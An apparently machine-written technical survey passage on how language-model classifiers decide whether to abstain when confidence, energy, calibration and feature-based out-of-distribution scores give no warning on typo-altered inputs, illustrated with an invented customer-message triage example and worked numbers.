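# Abstention by language models when out-of-distribution signals give no warning

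## Altered inputs, warning scores and the decision to abstain

A language model, or the system built around it, abstains when it refuses to answer a query. In the survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) count a plain "I don't know" as full abstention and a reply that both declines and guesses as partial abstention. They say a model may abstain because the query is faulty, confidence in the response is too low, or answering would conflict with human values. Most methods are based on confidence. The system scores each input and answers only if the score is on the accepting side of a threshold. These methods have difficulty when someone has altered the input but the score hardly changes.

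Suppose an assistant must mark each customer message "urgent" or "not urgent" and explain the choice in two sentences. A customer writes: "Our payment page has been down since nine and customers cannot check out. Yesterday's orders were not affected." The assistant marks the message "urgent" with 99% confidence and explains that customers cannot pay and that yesterday's orders are safe. If the customer had typed in a hurry, the message might have read: "Our paymnet page has been down sicne nine and customers cannot chekc out. Yesterday's orders were affected." This version has three typos and is missing the word "not". The assistant still marks it "urgent" with 99% confidence, and no warning appears, but the explanation now includes the false statement that yesterday's orders were affected.

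The example is invented, but its format is ordinary. *TickIt* (2025) describes a system that prompts a language model to give its reasoning before it decides whether a customer ticket needs escalating. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to analyse a support ticket and explain its priority assessment.

### Perturbed inputs and label-preserving changes

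A perturbed input is one altered by typos, deletions, rewording, added text or similar changes. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, for instance, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered 5, 10 or 20% of the characters or words in a text. They also paraphrased whole texts by machine-translating them into German and back.

A perturbation is label-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested models by applying such perturbations and counting a failure whenever the model's prediction changed. In one test they swapped two neighbouring letters in tweets sent to airlines, so that "thanks" became "thakns". Five sentiment classifiers, three of them commercial services, failed between 3.8% and 10.4% of the time.

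So a "label-preserving" change keeps the correct answer the same, but the model's answer may still change. Those classifiers date from 2019 and 2020, but newer models still have this problem. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with practising physicians on more than 6,000 clinical triage scenarios, using changes to the text that left the clinical situation intact. The models' recommendations were more sensitive than the physicians' to changes of gender and tone. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the altered texts made this worse. The running example therefore assumes that typos don't change the assistant's label, which would have to be shown for a real system.

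The missing "not" doesn't change the label, since a shop that cannot take payments has an urgent problem whatever happened to yesterday's orders. It does change the correct explanation, so whether a change to the input is harmless depends on which output is being considered.

### Background shift and semantic shift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the data used to train the model or fit its detector. A perturbed input is not necessarily OOD. If many messages in the training data contain typos, adding three typos to a message does not by itself make it OOD.

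For text, the most useful division of OOD inputs comes from Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They suppose that one can split the features of a text into two sets. Semantic features, such as the words that express approval in a review, vary with the label. Background features, such as genre or style, are statistically independent of it. If φ_b stands for the background features, φ_s for the semantic ones and y for the label, then

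p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b), while p(φ_s | y) ≠ p(φ_s).

A *background shift* is a change mainly in the first set. When book reviews replace film reviews, for example, "book" appears where "movie" did, but the words of praise stay much the same. A *semantic shift* is a change mainly in the second, typically because inputs come from a class absent from training, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Arora and his co-authors classify random spelling errors as background shift. For the assistant, a misspelt complaint is a background shift, if it is a shift at all. A job application sent to the support address is a semantic shift, because nobody designed either label for it.

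Image researchers use *covariate shift* to mean much the same thing as background shift. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, give the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and then applied to paintings of cats.

The missing "not" does not fit neatly into this division. It is background for the label "urgent", which does not depend on it, but clearly semantic for the explanation. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that splitting features into two disjoint sets is a simplifying assumption. The split also assumes that someone has already decided what the system should predict.

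### Two jobs for one score

Warning scores have two uses. *Shift detection* means deciding whether the input is unusual, and *error detection* means deciding whether the model's answer is wrong. Either can be true without the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set out both problems and tried the same simple score on each. That score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the model gives to its top label, which is 99% in the running example.

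*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) uses two definitions to show that detecting errors and detecting distribution shift can be entirely different tasks. A perfect error detector raises an alarm exactly when the model's answer differs from the true one. A perfect shift detector raises an alarm exactly when the input lies outside the training distribution. Only the first definition refers to the model, so replacing the model with a better one changes the perfect error detector, which then has fewer errors to catch, but not the perfect shift detector.

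For an input that really has been altered, there are four possible cases.

| Label | Score | Verdict as shift detection | Verdict as error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Silent | Miss | Correct result |
| Right | Raised | Correct result | False alarm |
| Wrong | Silent | Miss | Miss |
| Wrong | Raised | Correct result | Correct result |

A score is *silent* when it stays on the accepting side of its threshold although the input has changed. The misspelt message belongs in the first row. The score failed if it was meant to detect altered messages, but not if it was meant to catch wrong labels, because the message's label is still correct. A silent score fails at both tasks only when the label is wrong.

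For a clean message, the shift-detection column reverses because there is no alteration to find. The model can still give a wrong answer to a familiar-looking input, which Guérin and colleagues regard as the dangerous case, and a flawless shift detector lets that answer through. In the opposite case, where the model answers an unusual input correctly, a flawless shift detector reduces the system's availability by rejecting the correct answer.

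They conclude that researchers should grade monitors on how well they detect errors. They argue that shift detection was only a proxy for error detection, which can be measured directly where labelled test data exist. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) makes a similar proposal for images, which is to keep the inputs on which the model's prediction matches human expectation and reject the rest.

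They also object that nobody can say where "unusual" begins. When they brightened test photographs by increasing amounts, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step the pictures had plainly changed, but the classifier was still right four times in five. A researcher could start counting pictures as out-of-distribution at that step or the next, and the same detector would score differently depending on the choice. Deciding how many typos make a customer message unusual is no easier.

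Where a wrong answer would do serious harm, as in health care, Arora and colleagues think it reasonable to abstain on every input the system can detect as out-of-distribution, even though it will then answer less often. But they suggest that when the shift is mostly a background shift and the model handles it well, adapting the model may be a better use of effort than detecting the shift. The choice depends on how often inputs that look out-of-distribution lead to wrong answers. They always do under semantic shift, because no available label is right, but under background shift the rate depends on the model and has to be measured.

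Evaluation rules can settle this question without anyone noticing. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a classifier use two scores with two thresholds, one for each job, and accept an input only if it passes both. It counts every accepted OOD input as a failure. This is reasonable in the image experiments that illustrate the proposal, where the OOD images come from other datasets with other classes. Applied to the misspelt message, the same rule would count a correct answer of "urgent" as a failure.

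It is also doubtful whether confidence scores are suited to detecting distribution shift. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that these scores measure how uncertain a model is about which of its known labels to assign. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane has the features that separate the two. Similarly, a model may have little uncertainty about whether to label a message "urgent" or "not urgent" even when the message is very unusual.

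### From a score to a decision

An abstention policy is the rule a system uses to decide whether to answer, decline, ask a question or pass the case to a person. The simplest policy compares a score with a threshold. Heng and Soh write it as a classifier f and a selector g, which equals 1 when the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The system returns f's answer when g is 1 and abstains when g is 0.

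The idea of a classifier that may decline to answer goes back to Chow's *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), which considered how to read printed characters damaged by wear and machine noise with the fewest errors for a given rate of rejection. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the later field to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970. It distinguishes rejection for ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer from the features, from rejection for novelty, where the input is too unlike the training data.

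A selector's decisions depend heavily on the information it receives. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separated rejector, which filters inputs before the model runs, and a dependent rejector, which uses the model's output. Designers typically use separated rejectors only to detect novelty, because these rejectors have no access to the model's mistakes. A dependent rejector can respond to ambiguity, but it is only as good as its confidence measure. The rejector in the running example is dependent and uses the 99% figure, so its decision will not change if the typos leave that figure unchanged.

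Five invented messages are enough to show how one grades such a policy.

| Message | Confidence | Label | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Wrong | Altered |
| B | 80% | Right | Clean |
| C | 96% | Wrong | Clean |
| D | 98% | Right | Clean |
| E | 99% | Right | Altered |

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. With a threshold of 90% it answers C, D and E, so coverage is three in five, or 60%. Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the inputs it answers, here two in three, or 67%. With a threshold of 97% it answers only D and E, so coverage falls to 40% and selective accuracy rises to 100%. A system can nearly always raise its selective accuracy by answering fewer inputs, so neither figure means much without the other. Neither measures the harm done by declining a message, which a policy has to quantify separately.

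AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For error detection, the positives are the wrong answers, which should have lower confidence than the right ones. There are six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Message A has lower confidence than B, D and E, and C has lower confidence than D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are therefore ranked correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. For shift detection, the positives are the altered inputs, A and E. A has lower confidence than all three clean messages and E has lower confidence than none, so three of the six pairs are ranked correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5. The same five confidence scores detect errors fairly well but detect shift no better than guessing, largely because message E, the running example,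 is altered yet has the highest confidence.

Real data show the same split. Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. The shift did not reduce its accuracy, which was 94.4% on the Yelp reviews and 93.8% on the film reviews. Its confidence detected the shift at close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.575, although a language model fitted to the film reviews easily separated the two sets, with an AUROC of 0.987. They argue that a well-calibrated model, one whose confidence matches its accuracy, should stay confident on new inputs that it gets right. On this account, the near-chance result is consistent with good calibration, and shift detection is the wrong test of the classifier's confidence.

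Confidence scores do detect some shifts of this sort. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the confidence of a much simpler classifier, also trained on film reviews, separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. The AUROC for shift detection therefore depends on the model and the pair of datasets, and is not always low.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks inputs, so the raw scores can mislead even when AUROC is high. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to score higher, but a threshold of 90% confidence would have accepted much of the noise. They also warn that AUROC is a poor guide when positives are far rarer than negatives. For example, if one label in a thousand is wrong, most of the labels flagged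 for a person to check can be correct even when the score ranks very well.

All of these measures evaluate the label, but the assistant also writes two sentences. In the running example, the label is right and the score gives no warning, so there is no label error to detect, but the assistant still sends the false sentence about yesterday's orders. Zhang and colleagues found that even in plain classification, the word that most influences a prediction can change while the label stays the same. What is a system justified in doing with the label and the text around it when the score gives no warning?

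## Why scores computed from the output miss changes that leave it intact

A classifier gives each label a raw number, called a logit, and picks the label with the largest one. MSP, the logit margin and the energy score are all computed from the logits. If typing errors in a message don't change the logits, none of these scores change, however odd the message looks. When the logits do change a little, the effect on each score depends on how it combines them.

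### Three scores from three logits

Suppose the customer-message assistant had three labels, "urgent", "routine" and "spam", and a message produced the logits (8, 1, 0). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. The maximum softmax probability is therefore

MSP = exp(z_max) / Σ exp(z_i),

where z_i is the logit of label i and z_max is the largest logit. For this message it is 2,981 divided by 2,984.7, or 0.9988. The *logit margin* is the largest logit minus the runner-up, which is 8 − 1 = 7.

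Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score as a replacement for MSP. With their temperature parameter equal to 1, the formula is

E = −log Σ exp(z_i).

The natural logarithm of 2,984.7 is 8.001, so the energy is −8.001. Inputs with lower energy count as more familiar. Here is the same message beside two invented alterations.

| Logits | MSP | Margin | Energy |
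|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | 0.9988 | 7 | −8.001 |
| (7, 1, 0) | 0.9966 | 6 | −7.003 |
| (7, 0, −1) | 0.9988 | 7 | −7.001 |

In the last row, every logit has dropped by one. This divides every exponential by e, and the factor cancels in the MSP fraction, so the MSP doesn't change. The margin doesn't change either, but the energy rises by one, so it can be used to detect a uniform drop in the logits.

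Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two images and a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

A change in energy produces a warning only if it crosses a threshold. An energy threshold of −7.5 would reject both altered messages in the table, while one of −6 would accept all three messages. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold so that the detector accepts a high share of familiar inputs, so the threshold depends on how widely the energies of those inputs are spread. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 30 for the energy with its sign reversed, and a rise of one is small compared with that range.

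For a confident prediction, energy depends almost entirely on a single logit. Liu and colleagues derive the relation log MSP = E + z_max, which rearranges to

E = −z_max + log MSP.

The energy score equals the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) minus the largest logit. When the MSP is above 0.99, its logarithm is within about 0.01 of zero, so the energy is within about 0.01 of minus the largest logit. As long as typos leave that logit high, the energy stays low and the score doesn't flag the input.

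The training loss used by Liu and colleagues doesn't by itself determine how high or low the energy should be, because adding the same constant to every logit shifts the energy by the same amount but leaves the loss unchanged. They argue that training lowers the energy of the training data because it pushes up the logit of the correct label, but only experiments can show whether unfamiliar inputs have a lower largest logit and higher energy. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that familiar and unfamiliar inputs often have similar average logits, and that the familiar ones tend to have a sharper peak. It proposes a score based on the gaps between raw logits. Those gaps are the same for (8, 1, 0) and (7, 0, −1), so a gap score misses a uniform drop in the logits, which would change the energy.

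With only two labels, as in the original running example, MSP is a function of the margin γ alone:

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ)).

A confidence of 99% corresponds to a margin of 4.6 and 90% to a margin of 2.2, so typos could halve a margin of 4.6 and a 90% threshold would still accept the misspelt message. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high confidence of softmax classifiers to the exponential, because small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a lot. But near the top of the scale, raising the margin from 4.6 to 7 moves the confidence only from 99% to 99.9%.

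### Calibration describes a group of predictions

Calibration error might look like a remedy, since it compares confidence with the truth. To compute it, one sorts N predictions into groups of similar confidence and takes

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where group b contains n_b predictions with accuracy acc_b and average confidence conf_b.

Nobody can use the gap between confidence and accuracy to flag a single incoming message, because computing it requires the true label, and anyone who has the label doesn't need a warning. Accuracy on one message is either 1 or 0, so a prediction made with 99% confidence has a gap of 0.01 if it is right and 0.99 if it is wrong.

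ECE can also stay the same when a large share of the inputs changes. Suppose the assistant labels 100 messages, each with 99% confidence, and gets 99 right. Accuracy and average confidence are both 0.99, so the ECE is zero. Now suppose someone adds typos to 50 of the messages, but every label and confidence stays the same. The ECE is still zero, because it is computed only from confidence and correctness.

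If the typos had instead lowered the confidence on 50 correctly labelled messages to 97%, the average confidence would have fallen to 98%. With all 100 predictions in one group, the ECE would have risen to 0.01, even though no correct label had become wrong.

Grouping clean and altered messages together can also hide real damage. Suppose the assistant has 90% confidence in all 100 labels and is right on all 50 clean messages but only 40 of the 50 altered ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, so the ECE is again zero. The ECE for each half is 0.10, because the assistant is underconfident on clean messages and overconfident on altered ones. To find this, an evaluator needs to know the true labels and which messages were altered.

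The standard fix for poor calibration is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted label and the accuracy don't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) calls preserving accuracy a defining characteristic of the method.

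With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of inputs by MSP either. The scaled confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−γ/T)), which rises with the margin γ at any temperature T. A temperature of 2 would lower the misspelt message's confidence from 99% to 91%, and a threshold of 95% would then reject it. But these settings reject every message with a margin below 5.9, and a threshold of 99.7% would reject the same messages without any scaling.

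With more than two labels, changing the temperature can change which input has the higher confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. Image A has probabilities of 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05, while image B has one of 0.40 and three of 0.20, so A starts with the higher confidence. At a temperature of 0.3, B's confidence is 0.771 and A's is only 0.594. A low temperature magnifies the lead of the top class, and B's top class has a clear lead while A's has a close runner-up.

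Rabanser and Papernot (2025) report in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such reordering has little effect in practice. They compare selective classifiers with an ideal that accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a model is right on 90% of inputs, the ideal could answer those 90% without a mistake, and at 95% coverage its accuracy would be 90/95, or 94.7%. Real classifiers fall short partly because their scores rank some wrong answers above right ones. Rescaling the scores rarely changes that order, so Rabanser and Papernot recommend scores that use richer features or several models. If a misspelt message and its clean version have the same logits, temperature scaling cannot separate them, because they will have the same confidence at every temperature.

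### What a changed label implies about the margin

Another approach is to alter the input, run the model again and check whether the answers agree. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ask when this *consistency check* gives information that the first run did not. They work with images and six mild alterations, such as a two-degree rotation or slight blur. But their central inequality depends only on logits, so it holds for any classifier and any alteration, including typos.

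Let z be the logits for the original input and z′ the logits after the alteration. The *logit displacement* is Δ = z′ − z, and its length ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let t be the label with the largest original logit. The label flips if some other label j catches up with it:

z′_j ≥ z′_t.

Writing each new logit as the old one plus its displacement and rearranging gives

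z_t − z_j ≤ Δ_j − Δ_t.

The left side is at least the margin γ, because no rival is closer to t than the runner-up. The right side is at most |Δ_j| + |Δ_t|. Hence

γ ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_t|.

For any two numbers a and b, the square (a − b)² cannot be negative, and it follows that (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²). Taking a = |Δ_j| and b = |Δ_t|, the sum on the right is at most √2 times the square root of Δ_j² + Δ_t². Those are two of the squared entries that make up ‖Δ‖, so a flip requires

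γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

The message with logits (8, 1, 0) has a margin of 7, so an alteration can flip its label only if it moves the logits by at least 7/√2, or about 4.95. The displacement (−3.5, 3.5, 0) has exactly that length and produces the logits (4.5, 4.5, 0), a tie, which Kalita and Singh count as a flip. A constant smaller than √2 would therefore make the bound false. The alterations in the table moved the logits by 1 and 1.73, far too little to flip the label.

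A label flip requires a small margin or a large displacement, but neither guarantees a flip. For example, subtracting 10 from every logit gives a displacement of 17.3, but the label stays the same because all the logits fall by the same amount.

### When running the model again adds nothing

Kalita and Singh measure consistency in two ways. *Label stability* is the share of alterations that leave the label unchanged, and *confidence deviation* is the average absolute change in the MSP. They point out that confidence deviation is zero if the answer switches from "urgent" at 90% to "routine" at 90%.

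Both measures depend only on the clean logits and the displacements, and the system already has the clean logits after one run. The extra runs can help only if the displacements carry information about whether the answer is right. Kalita and Singh turn this into a condition. Take all inputs with the same clean logits z. If, among them, the displacements are statistically independent of whether the answer is right, then

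P(right | z, stability, deviation) = P(right | z).

In that case, no score built from all three quantities can detect errors with a higher AUROC than the best score built from the clean logits alone.

Two messages might both produce the logits (8, 1, 0), with "urgent" right for one and wrong for the other. Adding typos and measuring how far the logits move helps tell the messages apart if the logits tend to move further for the wrong answer, but not if both sets move by similar amounts. On ordinary test images, the displacement at a fixed margin barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

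Even where the condition holds, a consistency check could still beat MSP in practice, because MSP only approximates the best possible score built from the logits. That best score is the true probability of being right given those logits, which nobody knows exactly.

The condition should fail when something has already distorted the clean output. Suppose noise in a photograph has raised the logit of a wrong label. Blurring removes some of the noise, so the wrong answer may change while a right answer with the same logits stays the same. A spelling corrector might do the same for text, but Kalita and Singh tested only images.

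"Clean" here means the input as the system receives it. When a message is misspelt, the assistant has only the misspelt version, not the correctly typed original, and a consistency check alters that version further.

If the label stays "urgent" through all those further alterations, label stability is 1 and the check gives no warning, just as the 99% confidence gave none. Label agreement measures how consistently the model gives the same answer, and its answer to an unusual message can be as consistent as any other, whether right or wrong. Kalita and Singh describe models that had seen few training examples of some classes and gave stable but wrong answers when those classes were more common in the test. Label agreement also doesn't check the assistant's explanation, which contains the false sentence about yesterday's orders.

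### A certificate that the label will not flip

The inequality has a practical drawback because computing the displacement requires running the model on the altered input, which already gives the new label. Kalita and Singh avoid this problem with *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that set a threshold from the ranks of earlier measurements. Their *no-flip certificate* uses only the margin of the new input.

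To set it up, a designer collects n inputs, which need no labels, and applies a fixed set of alterations to each. For every input the designer records

R = √2 × (the largest displacement that any of the alterations caused).

The designer then picks a tolerated risk β, sorts the n values and takes the m-th smallest as the threshold q, where m is (n + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. A new input receives a certificate if its margin exceeds q. The guarantee is that

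P(the input receives a certificate and one of the alterations would flip its label) ≤ β.

With 99 calibration messages and a risk of 5%, m is 95. If the 95th smallest value of R were 6.2, a message with a margin of 7 would receive a certificate, but the running example, with its margin of 4.6, would not. With fewer than 19 calibration messages, m exceeds n at this level of risk, so no message can receive a certificate.

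If a message has a certificate and an alteration flips its label, its margin is above q and, by the flip inequality, at most √2 ‖Δ‖, which is at most its own R. Its R is therefore above q, which puts it among the top five of the 100 values, counting the new one. If the new message is equally likely to take any rank, the chance of this is at most 5 in 100.

That last step requires the 100 values to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this. If the designer calibrates on carefully typed messages and customers then start writing in a hurry on their phones, exchangeability can fail, and q may be too low. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes conformal guarantees as distribution-free but not "distribution-shift-free". Because the certificate needs no labels, the designer can at least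 recalibrate on recent messages from the same customers.

The guarantee is also narrower than the word "certificate" may suggest. It bounds the chance that an input both receives a certificate and has its label flip, not the chance that a certified input's label flips. If only 10% of messages received certificates, half of those could flip and the 5% bound would still hold, although Kalita and Singh observed far fewer flips than the bound allows. The guarantee applies only to the kinds of alteration used in calibration. It concerns whether the label would change, not whether it is correct, so a wrong label with a large margin also receives a certificate.

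### Scores that read the hidden features

Information missing from the output may still exist inside the model. Just before the final layer, a neural classifier represents the input as a list of numbers, its *hidden features* h. The final layer multiplies them by a table of weights W to get the logits, z = Wh, usually adding a constant for each label. If an alteration changes the features by some d for which Wd = 0, every logit stays the same. A classifier with 768 features and three labels has at least 765 independent directions in which the features can change without affecting any logit.

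Yang and colleagues base their method on a similar split, dividing the features into a part aligned with the predicted label's weights and a remainder orthogonal to it. They describe the remainder as everything the classifier discards, which is slightly overstated because changing it can still change the logits of the other labels. Only changes that W maps to zero leave all the logits unchanged.

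*Mahalanobis distance* is a common way to measure how unusual the features are. It compares them with the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data:

D² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features, which measures how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by it gives more weight to differences in directions where the training data vary little. Li and colleagues negate the score so that familiar inputs score higher.

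An invented classifier with two features and two labels shows how an output score can miss an unusual input. Its logits are h₁ for "urgent" and −h₁ for "not urgent", so the second feature has no effect on the output. Urgent messages have average features (4, 0) and the others (−4, 0). Within each class, the features are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. A typical urgent message at (4, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of zero from the urgent average. A misspelt complaint at (4, 5) has a squared distance of 0²/4 + 5²/1 = 25, which is very unusual for this training data. Mahalanobis distance therefore detects the complaint, but both messages have the logits (4, −4), so any score computed from the logits is the same for both, including MSP (0.9997) and energy (−4.0003).

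Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a model's features works less reliably with real classifiers. A model learns features that separate its own classes, and these need not separate familiar inputs from new ones. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

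Even where the features differ, most directions may be irrelevant. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that best distinguished a particular set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images in advance to choose those combinations, and combinations that suited one set worked worse on others. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate when there are many features. Across the five pairings of model and training data that Yang and colleagues tested, the average AUROC of Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.636 to 0.879.

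Yang and colleagues therefore combine two signals. For each class, they compute the average direction of the remainder, using as few as 13 training examples, and check whether a new input's remainder points the same way. They add the result to the energy score with its sign reversed, after putting both on a common scale. They argue that the two signals fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the features. Being perpendicular doesn't guarantee independence, and the reported correlation between the signals is 0.30 to 0.40. Still, an input with convincing logits can now trigger a warning if its remainder is unusual.

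Such a warning is evidence of a shift, but not necessarily of a wrong answer. In the invented classifier, moving from (4, 0) to (4, 5) can't change the predicted label, because the second feature doesn't affect it. Mahalanobis distance therefore adds only information that the classifier didn't use to choose "urgent". That information can still help predict errors if inputs with unusual features tend to be ones that no available label fits. Suppose a job application lands at (4, −5). It has the same logits as the misspelt complaint and the same squared distance of 25, but "urgent" is right for the complaint and wrong for the application. A threshold on distance would have to reject both or accept both.

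## Experiments on classifiers: which altered inputs the scores catch

Only measurement can show whether typos, a new genre or an added sentence changes the logits enough to trigger a warning. Most measurements come from classifiers, and the more detailed ones come from image classifiers.

### Confidence and perplexity detect different shifts

The main comparison on text dates from 2021. For *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He trained two models on the same familiar texts. One was RoBERTa, a classifier, and they used its MSP as the confidence score. The other was GPT-2, an early language model, and they used its *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the standard definition is

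perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})),

so a text full of words that the model gave a low probability has a high perplexity. They measured only shift detection, on 14 pairs of datasets and 8 sets of examples designed to trip models up.

They had a reason to expect the two scores to disagree. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label y for a text x is proportional to p(x | y) p(y). If background and semantic features are independent, this equals

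p(φ_b | y) p(φ_s | y) p(y).

Background features don't depend on the label, so p(φ_b | y) is the same for every label and cancels when the label probabilities are scaled to add up to one. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore doesn't change under a pure background shift, but perplexity depends on the whole text, including the background.

The results mostly fitted this account. Confidence did better under semantic shift. When a classifier trained on the five most common categories of news story was shown stories from 36 others, its confidence detected the new ones with an AUROC of 0.789, compared with 0.602 for perplexity. On Wikipedia articles, confidence scored 0.888 and perplexity 0.754. Perplexity did better under background shift in 11 of 12 pairs, including the film and Yelp reviews described earlier.

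Confidence did not fail equally on all 12 background shifts, however. Grouping them by what happened to the classifier's accuracy shows a clear pattern.

| Accuracy on the new texts | Dataset pairs | AUROC of MSP for shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rose by 0.6 to 6.9 points | 3 | 0.451 to 0.575 |
| Fell by 0.1 to 5.0 points | 4 | 0.561 to 0.671 |
| Fell by 6.3 to 22.6 points | 5 | 0.756 to 0.859 |

Confidence detected a background shift roughly to the extent that the shift lowered the model's accuracy. This is desirable in an error detector, though the sample was only twelve pairs drawn from six datasets. The lowest figure, 0.451, came from a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy rose from 75.1% on familiar data to 82.0% on unfamiliar data, and its confidence was also slightly higher on the unfamiliar data.

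The set closest to the misspelt customer message, out of eight designed to cause model errors, has random spelling errors in one word of the first sentence. MSP separated these texts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.577. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.439, below the chance level of 0.5, so the misspelt texts tended to be scored as slightly more probable than the ordinary ones. This is surprising, because a typo should make a text less probable.

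Irrelevant additions produced a worse failure. When the altered texts had "and true is true" appended five times, perplexity scored 0.196, far below chance, while MSP scored 0.516. Arora and colleagues explain that repetition is easy for language models to predict, so padding a text with a repeated phrase makes it look more familiar.

The texts contained enough information to distinguish misspelt from ordinary ones, since a simple word-count classifier trained on labelled examples of the alteration did so with an AUROC of 0.984. But training such a classifier requires knowing the alteration in advance, and if typos are expected, the system can correct them instead.

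### A score taken between the layers

Perplexity requires a second model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) proposed a score, BLOOD, that needs only the classifier's own weights. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, passes a text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into the next. BLOOD measures how much a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly. The score is the sum of the squared partial derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input, and a high value counts as a sign of an unfamiliar text.

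Computing all of J is expensive, so they estimate the sum. They draw random vectors v and w, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute

(wᵀJv)² = (Σ w_i J_ij v_j)².

Multiplying out the square gives terms J_ij² w_i² v_j², which average to J_ij², and cross terms, which average to zero. The expected value is therefore exactly the sum of the J_ij², and the estimate is the average of 50 such draws.

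They propose that training smooths the steps between layers for familiar texts and leaves the steps for other texts closer to what they were before training. They tested this with the same film-to-Yelp shift as Arora and colleagues, using RoBERTa and a similar model, ELECTRA. These are the AUROCs for shift detection.

| Score | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOD | 0.627 | 0.594 |
| MSP | 0.543 | 0.430 |
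| Energy | 0.502 | 0.387 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.594 | 0.393 |

BLOOD did best, but its figures were still low. With ELECTRA, the other three scores indicated that the Yelp reviews were more familiar than the film reviews the model was trained on. Jelenić and colleagues suspect this is because the models were more accurate on Yelp, where the reviews are longer and contain more cues.

Mahalanobis distance uses the hidden features, which the last section presented as a way to recover what the logits discard. With RoBERTa, it separated film reviews from sentences in a general corpus with an AUROC of 0.854. On Yelp reviews, for which the model's labels were still appropriate, its AUROC was only 0.594. A score that uses hidden features can therefore miss a shift that leaves the task unchanged.

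BLOOD's advantage also depends on the task. Under a semantic shift between newsgroups, BLOOD scored 0.616 with RoBERTa, while MSP scored 0.695. On patents, cutting the number of labels to two lowered BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA from 0.967 to 0.717 and raised MSP's from 0.786 to 0.932. BLOOD may therefore be the wrong choice for an assistant that chooses between only two labels, such as "urgent" and "not urgent".

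RoBERTa, GPT-2 and ELECTRA date from 2019 and 2020, and neither text study covers a current large model, so the numbers may well be different for newer models. When Arora and colleagues used a larger version of RoBERTa, its confidence was much better at detecting the shift from film reviews to Yelp reviews. They speculate that larger models represent some background features too.

### An added object can raise confidence

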